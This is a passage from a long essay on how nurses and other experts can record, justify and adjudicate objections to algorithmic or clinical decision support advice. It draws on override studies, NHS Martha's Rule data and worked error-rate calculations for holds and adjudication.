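*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support Early Warning System* describes the design of the trial, which ran for a year at two sites, in three phases, and randomly assigned groups rather than individual patients. The researchers planned to compare deaths in hospital, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unexpected transfers to intensive care and readmissions within 30 days. *Nurses as guardians of time* cites the resulting work, published in *Nature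 Medicine*, as an example of how nurses' surveillance can predict deterioration in real time.

This approach can pick up the concern of a nurse who is too busy or too deferential to speak. But even a large improvement in patients' outcomes would only support using the signal as a reason to look at the patient. The pattern doesn't show whether the nurse disagrees with a particular treatment, or why. If a protocol requires extra readings after an alert, she may chart more without being worried at all. She also hasn't made a statement that she could later withdraw or correct. CONCERN may show where somebody ought to ask a nurse for her opinion, but it doesn't record an objection.

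### A flag, a phrase, a code or a sentence

The simplest explicit record is a single flag meaning "I am worried". It suits unease because it takes a second and requires no reason. Many hospitals accept worry as grounds for calling a rapid response team, a group of clinicians who treat patients in sudden decline, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues describe it as the most common criterion for doing so. But a colleague who sees only the flag can't tell whether to check the patient, the data or the drug. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note in *When Nurses Worry* that it is not always clear what worry means.

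A graded scale can also record how urgent a concern is, but it is harder to tell whether two people use the grades the same way. When a charge nurse and a bedside nurse scored the same patients in the Mayo study, they gave the same grade 70 per cent of the time and agreed 93 per cent of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. The second figure is weak evidence that they worried about the same patients. Nurses scored nearly 98 per cent of all patients as not deteriorating at the start of a shift, so two nurses who worried about entirely different patients would still have agreed most of the time.

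Some professions instead use spoken challenges that escalate in steps. Hospitals teach a sequence called "CUS", in which a member of staff first says "I am concerned", then "I am uncomfortable" and finally "this is a safety issue". Under aviation's two-challenge rule, a crew member who gets no adequate response to a concern raises it again, and may take further action if the second challenge also fails. Both methods give a junior person a set way to become more insistent. They also show whether anyone responded, which a worry score does not. But the phrases work only if the listener has learned the same sequence, since "I am uncomfortable" can otherwise easily sound like a remark about the speaker's nerves. They also leave no record unless somebody writes them down.

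When Mayo nurses raised a score to 2, the provider came to the bedside in 29 per cent of cases. This rose to only 43 per cent for a score of 4, which marked the most serious worry. Providers had no explicit briefing on the scores, and may have dealt with some calls adequately by telephone.

Reason codes, chosen from a fixed list, are quick to enter and easy to count. Drug-alert systems have collected huge numbers of them, but many are nearly useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where staff had eleven options. They selected no reason for 37.7 per cent of the overrides. For another 43.3 per cent they chose "physician approved override", which identifies who made the decision but not why.

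A menu of override reasons may leave out disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 1,243 firings of a blood pressure alert for patients with kidney disease. Doctors who overrode it could choose to repeat the measurement, order a different dose, discuss it with the patient, review the chart or select "other". No option meant that the recommendation was wrong for this patient. Yet when users typed comments, disagreement was a common theme, along with patients who could not tolerate the drug. An administrator who counted only the menu choices would have seen many plans to check something but almost no objections.

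Free text lets people raise problems that the menu's designers did not foresee, if they use it. At the Saudi hospitals, people typed something for fewer than 0.5 per cent of overrides, and 68 per cent of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, providers chose "other" for 98 overrides but mostly left the text box empty. Six of the few explanations they typed were that another provider had recommended the drug.

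The few real comments can still be very useful. Aaron and colleagues (2019) found software faults by reading the irritated remarks that clinicians typed when they overrode alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes faults of this kind. One alert, which told physicians to verify a patient's home medications, fired if they opened the task before the pharmacist had finished. Another fired by accident when an outpatient clinician looked at the record. A physician can describe either fault in a one-line comment but would be unlikely to find it on a menu of clinical reasons.

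Repeated overrides of an alert can also reveal faults in it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers and pharmacists both overrode two frequent types of alert more than 90 per cent of the time. One warned about two anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots, whenever the prescriptions fell within 14 days of each other, even if the patient never had both at once. The other warned about pairs of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, but did not use recent heart tracings. The researchers proposed a screening period suited to the interaction for the first, and a rule that uses the patient's latest measurement for the second.

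All of this depends on somebody reading the record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has suggested that organisations collect data on how often and why people overrule AI output. Software can count the overrides automatically, but a person needs to read the reasons, because software may ignore free text, as Australia's home-care algorithm does.

An expert could also give a confidence rating, such as "70 per cent sure that this advice is wrong". The Mayo scale combines worry and certainty, but a nurse may be only slightly suspicious of a treatment that would be fatal if she were right, or certain of an error that hardly matters. Rating worry and certainty separately would let a reviewer give the first case priority. But a percentage means little until someone has checked whether objections rated at 70 per cent prove correct about seven times in ten. An expert who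 objects twice a year will never make enough objections for that check.

### What happens when people must write a reason

A "comply or explain" rule requires anyone who departs from the advice to give a reason. The best evidence on the effect of requiring a reason comes from antibiotic prescribing, since doctors often prescribe antibiotics for infections that the drugs cannot cure. In an intervention called accountable justification, the prescribing software displayed the guidelines and prompted the clinician to justify the prescription.

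The first trial was ambiguous. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a randomised pilot, prescribing for diagnoses that do not warrant antibiotics fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent of visits, but the fall was not significantly related to the justification prompt or to either of the other two interventions. The clinicians' habits may have changed because they had all completed an educational module beforehand and knew that researchers were watching.

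*Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment of acute respiratory infections* describes the design of the larger trial that the researchers ran next. They randomised whole practices to receive any combination of the three interventions, or none, and Meeker and colleagues (2016) reported the results. According to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with the intervention than without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials in children, also found that interventions that included accountability and feedback had more consistent effects than other kinds.

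Having to write a reason changes what clinicians do, but it is much less clear that the same requirement would improve objections. Meeker and colleagues studied prescriptions that were inappropriate by definition, so every one that a clinician abandoned counted as a gain. Some objections to an expert system are right, and an organisation that makes objecting harder will lose some of those along with the mistaken ones.

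In the terms Woods borrowed from radar operators, requiring a written reason for each objection might improve experts' sensitivity, because writing makes people think, or it might only raise the amount of evidence they want before they object. Suppose experts file 100 objections, of which 40 are right, and the number filed falls to 60 once the organisation makes a written reason compulsory. If 38 of the 60 are right, the requirement has removed mostly bad objections. If 24 are right, the proportion is still 40 per cent, and the requirement has only discouraged people from objecting. The total falls by the same amount in both cases, so to tell them apart, the organisation would have to keep checking outcomes where nobody objected.

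An expert who is uneasy but can't yet explain what is wrong will fail a requirement to give a reason, however accurate she tends to be. The Mayo reviewers confirmed 77 per cent of the possible deteriorations that nurses reported, and the nurses didn't have to give reasons. A compulsory text box would have kept out some of those warnings, and would probably have produced a few meaningless entries like "CCCC".

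If, as the antibiotic trials suggest, writing a justification makes people less likely to do something, an organisation can ask for one from whoever wants to go ahead despite an objection, rather than from the person objecting. The nurse would then only need to register her worry, and the person who dismissed it would have to explain why.

### Martha's Rule

England's National Health Service (NHS) has a national scheme for raising concerns that someone has already dismissed. Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in 2021, after hospital staff failed to respond to her family's concerns that she was getting worse. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, patients, families and staff can call for a rapid review by a different team if they think that a patient is deteriorating and that nobody is responding.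 Mondaq's *What Is Martha's Rule, And How Can It Protect Your Rights?* explains that callers may have to describe their concern briefly. They don't need a diagnosis. The rule is not a statute, but the NHS's standard contract obliges hospital trusts to implement it by 31 March 2027.

The service received 19,177 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es*. A detailed breakdown covers the first 13,481, up to March 2026, in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026):

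| Who called | Calls | About acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families and carers | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patients | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Staff calls were about twice as likely as families' calls to concern acute deterioration. Many of the calls that did not concern deterioration still revealed a clinical concern, such as a medication problem or a delayed investigation. Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer to more intensive or specialist care and 1,930 to some other change in treatment. In the other 1,832, the reviewing team gave advice but did not intervene.

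The figures also make it possible to compare human worry with a scoring system, which can rarely be done. Hospitals calculate an early warning score from measurements such as heart rate and temperature, and staff are expected to escalate the patient's care when the score is high. Hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration made from June 2025 to March 2026. In 1,816 of these, or 81 per cent, the score would not have triggered escalation. The reviewing team nevertheless transferred the patient or changed the treatment in 1,248 of those 1,816 cases.

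For those 1,248 patients, somebody's concern led to a change in care that the score would not have prompted, though nobody knows how many would have received the same care a few hours later. When a score does trigger escalation, staff usually respond and the family has no reason to call the helpline, so most calls are about patients with reassuring scores. The 81 per cent is therefore not the rate at which the score misses deteriorating patients. NHS England advises caution because it releases the data as management information, not as a comparison of escalation tools.

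Staff rarely use the service. In March 2026, 216 hospital sites reported a total of 156 staff calls, fewer than one per site. Staff may not need it, because they can already ask a senior colleague or call a rapid response team. They may also be reluctant to bring in outsiders to review their own team's care. The call data can't distinguish between these explanations, because they don't include the times a nurse decided not to call.

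The rule would not have fitted Hart's situation neatly either. The NHS is only now extending it to emergency departments and is due to finish by March 2028. It is also designed for patients who are already getting worse, whereas Hart feared that the next treatment would harm his patient.

### A specimen form for the sepsis case

The form below is for a nurse in Hart's position. Its entries are based on his account, except for the ratings, which are invented. Only the first two fields are required, and a colleague can fill in the others while the nurse looks after the patient.

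| Field | Specimen entry | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What I object to: the data, the conclusion or the treatment | Treatment: intravenous fluids under the sepsis protocol | The blood-pressure alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* had no code for disagreement, so users had to type it. |
| 2. How worried I am, from 0 to 4 | 3 | Nurses' scores predicted deterioration without a stated reason, as Romero-Brufau and colleagues found. |
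| 3. What prompted this (tick any) | Something missing from the chart | The Dutch worry indicators give nurses words for unease. This option is an addition to them, for facts that the software lacks. |
| 4. In my own words (optional) | Dialysis catheter below the collarbone. The fluid could end up in her lungs. | Free text catches what a menu omits, but compulsory text invites nonsense. |
| 5. What I am asking for | A physician to see her before the fluids start | At Mayo, even the highest worry score brought a provider to the bedside less than half the time. |
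| 6. How sure I am that the advice is wrong (optional) | 60% | A small chance of serious harm can matter more than a certain but trivial error. |
| 7. Reason for going ahead anyway (the person who decides fills this in) | The alert calls for fluids | Prompts for a justification reduced inappropriate prescribing, so the burden falls on dismissing the objection. |
| 8. Finding (a reviewer fills this in later, without seeing fields 2 and 6) | Blank | Without outcomes, nobody can tell whether the form attracts good objections or discourages them. |

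Field 7 might have been the most useful one that day. "The alert calls for fluids" doesn't mention the catheter, and a charge nurse who had to write that down might have noticed that it didn't address Hart's warning.

Field 6 has the weakest support and would be the first to drop if staff found the form too long. Field 2 needs testing in its new role because the Mayo nurses were scoring whether a patient was deteriorating, while a nurse who uses this form is worried about what a treatment will do. A hospital should compare its first few hundred scores with the findings in field 8 before it lets a low score count against an objection.

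## How often the objecting expert is right

The example form for the sepsis case ends with a field where a reviewer later records whether the nurse was right. After a year of these records, a hospital could well find that most of its nurses' objections were mistaken. Seventy years of research on prediction suggest this, and some of the researchers concluded that staff should nearly always follow a good system, even when its advice looks wrong to them.

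### The case for following the system

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting such things as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a psychiatric patient would recover. In clinical prediction a trained professional weighs the facts informally, while in statistical prediction a formula combines them the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and in all of them the formula did at least as well as the professionals, although many of the formulas were crude. By 1996, when he wrote a new preface, the count had reached 136. No more than 5 per cent of these studies favoured the clinician, according to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

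Meehl also gave the best-known exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would then disregard the formula. A broken-leg case is one with a rare, decisive fact that the system does not take into account.

The dialysis catheter that Adam Hart noticed may only have seemed as decisive as a broken leg. A broken leg makes it almost certain that someone will stay home, but researchers still disagree about how much harm a standard dose of fluid does to dialysis patients.

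Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in the journal *Science* in 1989 that experts make this mistake often. When experts are free to depart from a formula, they see too many exceptions, and their wrong departures outnumber their right ones. The case for following the system then rests on three claims:

1. Over the whole run of cases, the system predicts at least as well as the expert.
2. Facts that the system lacks and that would reverse its advice are rare.
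3. Experts often mistake an ordinary fact for a decisive one, so they depart from the advice too often.

If all three are true, departures cause more errors than they correct. An organisation would then do better to forbid them, provided that an objection takes effect as soon as the expert makes it. If somebody else checks each objection first, most objections can be wrong without doing much damage.

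### Whether the system predicts better

Part of a formula's advantage is consistency. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes an experiment at an aluminium retailer, where researchers built a model of each salesperson that learned that person's pricing habits and applied them automatically. When salespeople could see their model's price and adjust their own, profits on those quotes were 11 per cent higher than in a control condition. The model lacked some of what the salesperson knew about the deal, but it did better in most cases because its pricing did not drift over time. In some cases the salesperson's price was still more profitable.

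Meehl's studies compared experts with formulas, but staff who can object work with the system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments on such pairings. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Working together improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better.

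The benchmark is demanding, because an organisation doesn't always know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better. The pattern still supports following the system, since it is what one would expect if people often overrule a system that is better than they are.

These findings have held up as the models have changed. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating version of the same exercise, AI agents find new studies, extract the results and recalculate the average with minimal human involvement. In October 2026 the gap was 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the gap may not have grown, but there is no sign that it has closed.

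Both figures are averages over many kinds of task, and neither shows how often a doctor is right when she disagrees with a current language model. To measure that, a trial would have to record which cases the model got wrong and which ones the doctor objected to, as well as how accurate the two were together.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to a single disputed case. A nurse could be worse than the software at spotting sepsis across 1,000 patients and still be right about the one whose catheter is missing from the chart. To test the claim that experts see too many exceptions, researchers have to look at the cases where experts departed from the advice.

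### Whether experts see too many exceptions

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call handling. Applicants took an online test, and an algorithm graded them green, yellow or red. After firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25 per cent longer. Managers saw the grades but could hire whomever they liked. The data cover 445 managers and about 91,000 hires made after testing began.

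In this study, an exception meant hiring an applicant while someone with a better grade went unhired. For each pool of applicants, the researchers counted the exceptions and divided the count by the largest number possible in that pool. The average was 22 per cent.

Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse workers, which suggests that they did not make exceptions only when they knew something useful. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above the average, the people hired stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time. This mattered to the firms because half of all workers left within 99 days and the first weeks were spent on paid training. Where the researchers had data on output per hour, they found no sizeable gain from exceptions, so the managers do not seem to have been accepting shorter stays in return for faster work.

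The study has no record of job offers, which could make managers look worse than they were. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. The result still held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where such false exceptions are less likely.

These managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so, like loan officers, they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues also caution that a manager's private knowledge may be more valuable when hiring for skilled work.

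Judges are more highly trained, but most judges in a bail study did no better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or face a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

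A lenient judge will see more missed court dates and new arrests (together, "misconduct") than a strict one, even if both are equally good at prediction. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, for example, the researchers estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the court had instead released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

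On this measure, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides no better than random choices.

A court could not have picked out those six by counting overrides, because the strong and weak judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups also had similar years of experience, but the strong judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the strong judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weak judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. Weak judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which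 someone else was accused of a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

Pressure on judges to follow an algorithm does not necessarily improve their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual habits soon afterwards.

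Evidence from hiring and bail supports the claim that experts, on average, see too many exceptions, but it comes from conditions that don't favour experts. The bail judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A nurse who has spent the morning with a patient has seen far more than those judges had.

### Where experts know something the system lacks

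An American car-parts retailer used software to flag poorly performing products for removal from its stores. Its buyers, called merchants, rejected more than half of the recommendations. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested whether the merchants were right. For 12 months, the retailer honoured their overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random.

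Profitability was 5.77 per cent lower in the stores that honoured the overrides. But the overrides raised profitability by more than 23 per cent for parts that were new to the market, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The overall result was negative because the vast majority of the parts were older.

The researchers had a plausible explanation. A new part has no sales history for the software to analyse. While a car is under warranty, dealers handle the repairs and buy the parts from manufacturers, so the manufacturers learn early which parts are in demand. The researchers heard in interviews that merchants talk to these manufacturers all the time, but the software had no access to those conversations.

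This complicates the claim that decisive facts are rare. New products are a small category, making up 521 of the 17,476 products in a later experiment by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele. But a retailer knows in advance which products are new, whereas a broken leg could affect any case. The retailer can therefore let its merchants decide on new products and follow the software on old ones.

The later experiment, at a chain selling spare parts, also changed what the merchants could do. They adjusted the sales forecast that went into the software, and the software then worked out the stock. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that this raised profitability by 4.92 per cent compared with leaving everything to the software. Neither experiment compared the two kinds of intervention directly, so other differences may explain why one lost money and the other made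 it. Still, correcting an input lets experts contribute a fact they know and leave the calculation to the software, which is probably better at it. This supports the first field of the specimen form, which separates objections to the data from other objections.

In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) had language models score up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and asked which aspects most needed a human reviewer. The best choices were those where human scores varied in ways the model's scores did not track, provided that the variation helped predict a paper's overall rating. Choosing the aspects where human and model disagreed most did substantially worse.

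For example, a reviewer who always marks two points lower than the model disagrees with it on every paper, but anyone who knows this habit can predict the reviewer's score without asking. The study was a simulation in which a language model extracted the "human" scores from old reviews, so it does not show how live reviewers would perform. It does suggest that when an expert objects to everything for the same reason, only the first objection gives the organisation new information, and that the remedy may be to correct the system.

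### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, unknowingly took part in a more direct test. When someone phones the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report for investigation. From August 2016, software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool showed the worker a score from 1 to 20. The software used government records to estimate how likely the county was to later remove a child from the home or receive another report. If any child in the family had a removal score of 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

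The county later discovered that a fault had given the tool wrong inputs, often zeros for families that had a history. Most of the scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were badly wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what the workers did. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

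Workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the screened-in families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

Workers were worse at noticing when a score was too high. They screened in 66 per cent of all the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of the cases that it labelled mandatory only because of a miscalculation. So they overrode 43 per cent of the wrong labels, but also about a third of all mandatory labels. Many of these decisions may have been justified, because workers had to consider more than the score, but an override was not a very reliable sign that the label was wrong.

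De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers could correct the scores because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still intact. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. It is an open question whether people who had only ever worked with the score would do as well. David Woods had a related worry, that unused skills fade.

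The study measured the workers mainly against the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction. It therefore shows that experts can catch a system working from bad data, but not that they can predict better than one working from good data, which most of the bail judges failed to do. An organisation that requires its staff to follow a system loses this protection against faults, even if the system predicts better than they do when it works.

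### When nobody sees what would have happened

If a bail algorithm recommends release but the judge detains the defendant, nobody will ever know whether the judge prevented a crime or jailed a harmless person, because a defendant in a cell can't miss a court date or commit a new offence. Court records do show when a judge releases someone by mistake.

Comparing only the defendants who went free can mislead, because judges presumably detained the ones who worried them most. Angelova and colleagues show that, without assumptions about how the detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could lie anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. The ends of that range come from assuming that all of the detained defendants would have offended or that none would have.

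Their way out relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place. In simplified form, it worked like this:

1. Take all the defendants whose risk score falls at or below some cutoff. Since the rota is close to random, each judge sees a similar mix of them.
2. Compare judges who release many of these defendants with judges who release fewer, and see how misconduct changes with the release rate.
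3. Extend that trend to an imaginary judge who releases all of them. If misconduct is 10 per cent when judges release 80 per cent and 12 per cent when they release 90 per cent, a straight line gives 14 per cent at full release.
4. Use that figure as the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at this cutoff, and repeat the exercise for other cutoffs.

The numbers in the third step are invented. The method depends on the trend continuing beyond the judges the researchers could observe, but they got similar results when they drew the trend line in other ways.

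Hoffman and colleagues could observe how some rejected job applicants turned out, because managers sometimes passed over a well-graded applicant and hired the same person in a later month. Green applicants hired this way stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red applicants whom managers had preferred to them, and yellow applicants stayed about 12 per cent longer than the red ones. Green applicants also stayed 4 per cent longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them, but that estimate is imprecise. It remains unknown how long applicants whom no manager ever hired would have stayed.

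The car-parts retailer had the cleanest way to check who was right, because it followed the software's advice in some stores and the merchants' decision in others. A hospital could rarely do the same with patients, because randomly ignoring a nurse's warning would be indefensible unless doctors were unsure which treatment was better.

As with the coughing children, a successful objection in a hospital can remove the evidence that it was right. If a physician dismisses a nurse's objection to fluids, the hospital sees what the fluids do. But physicians probably dismiss weaker objections more often, so a hospital that judged its nurses by those cases alone would underrate them.

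In practice, the hospital can instead ask people who weren't involved to review the cases. They can read what was known at the time, without being told what the nurse advised, and say which treatment they would have chosen. They also need to review a random sample of cases in which nobody objected. Otherwise the hospital learns how many objections were right but not how many errors its nurses missed.

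### What objections do to the error rate

With both kinds of sample, an organisation can work out whether objections are helping. Suppose a system makes two-way decisions, such as whether or not to give a treatment, and 5 per cent of its recommendations are wrong. The expert objects to 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 decisions:

1. The system gets 50 wrong and 950 right.
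2. The expert objects to 30 of the 50 errors and to 95 of the 950 correct answers.
3. That makes 125 objections, of which 30 are right, or 24 per cent.
4. If every objection overrides the advice, the expert corrects 30 errors but creates 95 new ones. Adding the 20 errors that the expert missed gives 115, so the error rate rises from 5 to 11.5 per cent.
5. Suppose instead that an adjudicator decides each dispute, and upholds 80 per cent of the right objections and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. This corrects 24 errors and creates 9.5. The total is 50 − 24 + 9.5 = 35.5, so the error rate falls to 3.55 per cent.

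In this example, about three in four of the expert's objections are wrong, but they still help the adjudicator choose which eighth of the cases to look at. A recommendation has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong before the expert reviews it. That chance rises to 24 per cent if the expert objects and falls to about 2.3 per cent if the expert stays silent.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. In the table, each row changes one feature of the example and leaves the others alone.

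| Change to the example | Error rate of the system alone | Share of objections that are right | Error rate if every objection overrides | Error rate with the adjudicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 24% | 11.5% | 3.55% |
| The system errs in 20% of cases | 20% | 60% | 16% | 11.2% |
| The system errs in 1% of cases | 1% | 5.7% | 10.3% | 1.51% |
| The expert objects to 90% of errors | 5% | 32.1% | 10% | 2.35% |
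| The expert objects to only 2% of correct answers | 5% | 61.2% | 3.9% | 2.79% |
| The adjudicator upholds 60% of right objections and 30% of wrong ones | 5% | 24% | 11.5% | 6.05% |

Automatic overrides improve more when the expert makes fewer needless objections than when the expert catches additional errors. Correct answers are much more common than errors, so objecting to even a small share of them produces many needless objections. In the original example, automatic overrides reduce errors only if the expert objects to fewer than about 3.2 per cent of correct answers.

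In symbols, let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of errors to which the expert objects, and *f* the share of correct answers to which the expert objects. The share of objections that are right is *eh* / (*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*). Automatic overrides help only when this is more than half. If an adjudicator upholds a share *u* of the right objections and *w* of the wrong ones, the final error rate is:

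*e* − *ehu* + (1 − *e*)*fw*

Adjudication therefore reduces errors only if the corrections, *ehu*, outnumber the new errors, (1 − *e*)*fw*. In the original example, the adjudicator must uphold right objections at more than 3.2 times the rate of wrong ones. If the system errs in only 1 per cent of cases, the ratio must exceed 16.5, so the adjudicator in the example, with a ratio of 8, would increase the number of errors.

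If an organisation replaces its software with a better version and its experts keep objecting as before, a larger share of their objections will be wrong, even though the experts are no worse at their jobs. A review process that used to reduce errors could start to add them, which is the best argument for following a very accurate system. The organisation would have to measure the new system's error rate on its own cases to tell whether this had happened, because a fault like the one in Allegheny County can make a good system much less accurate without anyone noticing.

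Real experts may not tell errors from correct answers as well as the one in the example. If they objected to 43 per cent of errors and 34 per cent of correct answers, roughly the rates at which Allegheny's workers departed from mandatory labels, only about 6 per cent of their objections would be right. The same adjudicator would then raise the error rate from 5 to about 6.5 per cent. The comparison is harsh on the workers, who were deciding whether to investigate a family, not whether the software had made a mistake, but it shows how much depends on the expert's ability to recognise errors.

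The table also gives every error equal weight. Suppose following wrong advice does four times as much harm as rejecting correct advice. In the original example, the system alone then causes 50 × 4 = 200 units of harm, and automatic overrides cause 20 × 4 + 95 = 175. Overriding on every objection now causes less harm than never overriding, even though 76 per cent of the objections are wrong. The adjudicator still causes the least harm, at 26 × 4 + 9.5 = 113.5.

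An expert can fairly point to such a difference when a mistaken objection would cause only a short delay. Hart could not be sure that a mistake would do so little harm. His patient's blood pressure was dangerously low, and if the catheter was not as decisive as it appeared, withholding the fluids might have harmed her as much as giving them.

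## Suspending the action while the objection is considered

The adjudicator in those calculations decides each dispute instantly and at no cost. A real adjudicator needs time to hear about the case, reach the bedside or open the file, and think. Meanwhile, someone has to decide whether to keep the fluids running. If they continue, a ruling in the nurse's favour may come too late, but stopping them deprives a patient who needs them.

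### Five choices that define a hold

An organisation that wants its experts to be able to suspend an action has to settle five things in advance:

1. Who may place the hold.
2. What it stops.
3. How long it lasts.
4. What happens when it expires.
5. Who may lift it.

Adam Hart had to improvise all five. Neither account of his case mentions a rule that gave nurses the power to refuse. His hold had no time limit, and the charge nurse could have ended it by asking a colleague to start the fluids. Its best feature was that it stopped only the fluids, so staff could still take the woman's vital signs and the physician could order dopamine. A hold on "the sepsis protocol" would also have suspended treatments Hart did not object to.

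Who can lift a hold matters as much as who can place one. If the charge nurse can lift it, the hold is only a request that she reconsider, and if only Hart can lift it, he has a veto. For the hold to lead to a real review, a third person must decide whether to lift it, and that person must be available when the dispute arises. Many more people can be allowed to place holds, just as Martha's Rule lets families call for a review, provided that a mistaken hold is short and does little damage.

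### Approval first, or action unless someone objects

Some actions wait until a person approves them, while others go ahead at a set time unless a person objects. The two rules give the same result if an attentive expert reviews every case. If nobody reviews a case, the action stays on hold under the first rule but goes ahead under the second.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and the expert leaves 100 unreviewed. If the unreviewed recommendations are typical, 95 are right and 5 are wrong. None of the 100 is carried out if approval is required, but all are if the system acts by default. In this example, requiring approval does less harm only if carrying out a wrong recommendation is more than 19 times as harmful as failing to carry out a right one. This is plausible for an amputation but unlikely for a repeat prescription.

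An objection window also has to be long enough for the expert to see the case. A caseworker who gets a day's notice on a Friday evening has no real chance to object, but the record will show that she didn't object. Requiring approval has a similar weakness, because a click doesn't prove that anybody read the case.

### When a hold is worth its cost

Whether to suspend a disputed action depends on six quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the objection is right. Let *r* be the chance that a review upholds the objection if it is right, and *f* the chance that a review upholds it if it is wrong. Let *L* be the loss from acting on bad advice, *M* the loss from rejecting good advice, and *c* the loss from the delay, all in the same units.

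1. Without a hold, staff follow the advice. It is bad with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *pL*.
2. With a hold, the organisation pays *c* whatever happens.
3. It still loses *L* if the objection was right but the review rejected it, which adds *p*(1 − *r*)*L*.
4. It loses *M* if the objection was wrong but the review upheld it, which adds (1 − *p*)*fM*.
5. The hold is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fM*. Subtracting *p*(1 − *r*)*L* from both sides leaves:

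*prL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fM*

The hold is worthwhile only if the review prevents more harm than the review and the delay cause together. In the earlier example, 24 per cent of the expert's objections were right, and the adjudicator upheld 80 per cent of the right ones and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. If either kind of mistake does 100 units of harm, the review prevents 0.24 × 0.8 × 100 = 19.2 units and causes 0.76 × 0.1 × 100 = 7.6. The delay must therefore cause less than 11.6 units. If every minute of waiting caused one unit, the adjudicator would have a little over eleven minutes.

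| Change to the example | Cost of delay below which the hold pays |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| Acting on bad advice costs 400 | 69.2 |
| Rejecting good advice costs 400 | The hold never pays |
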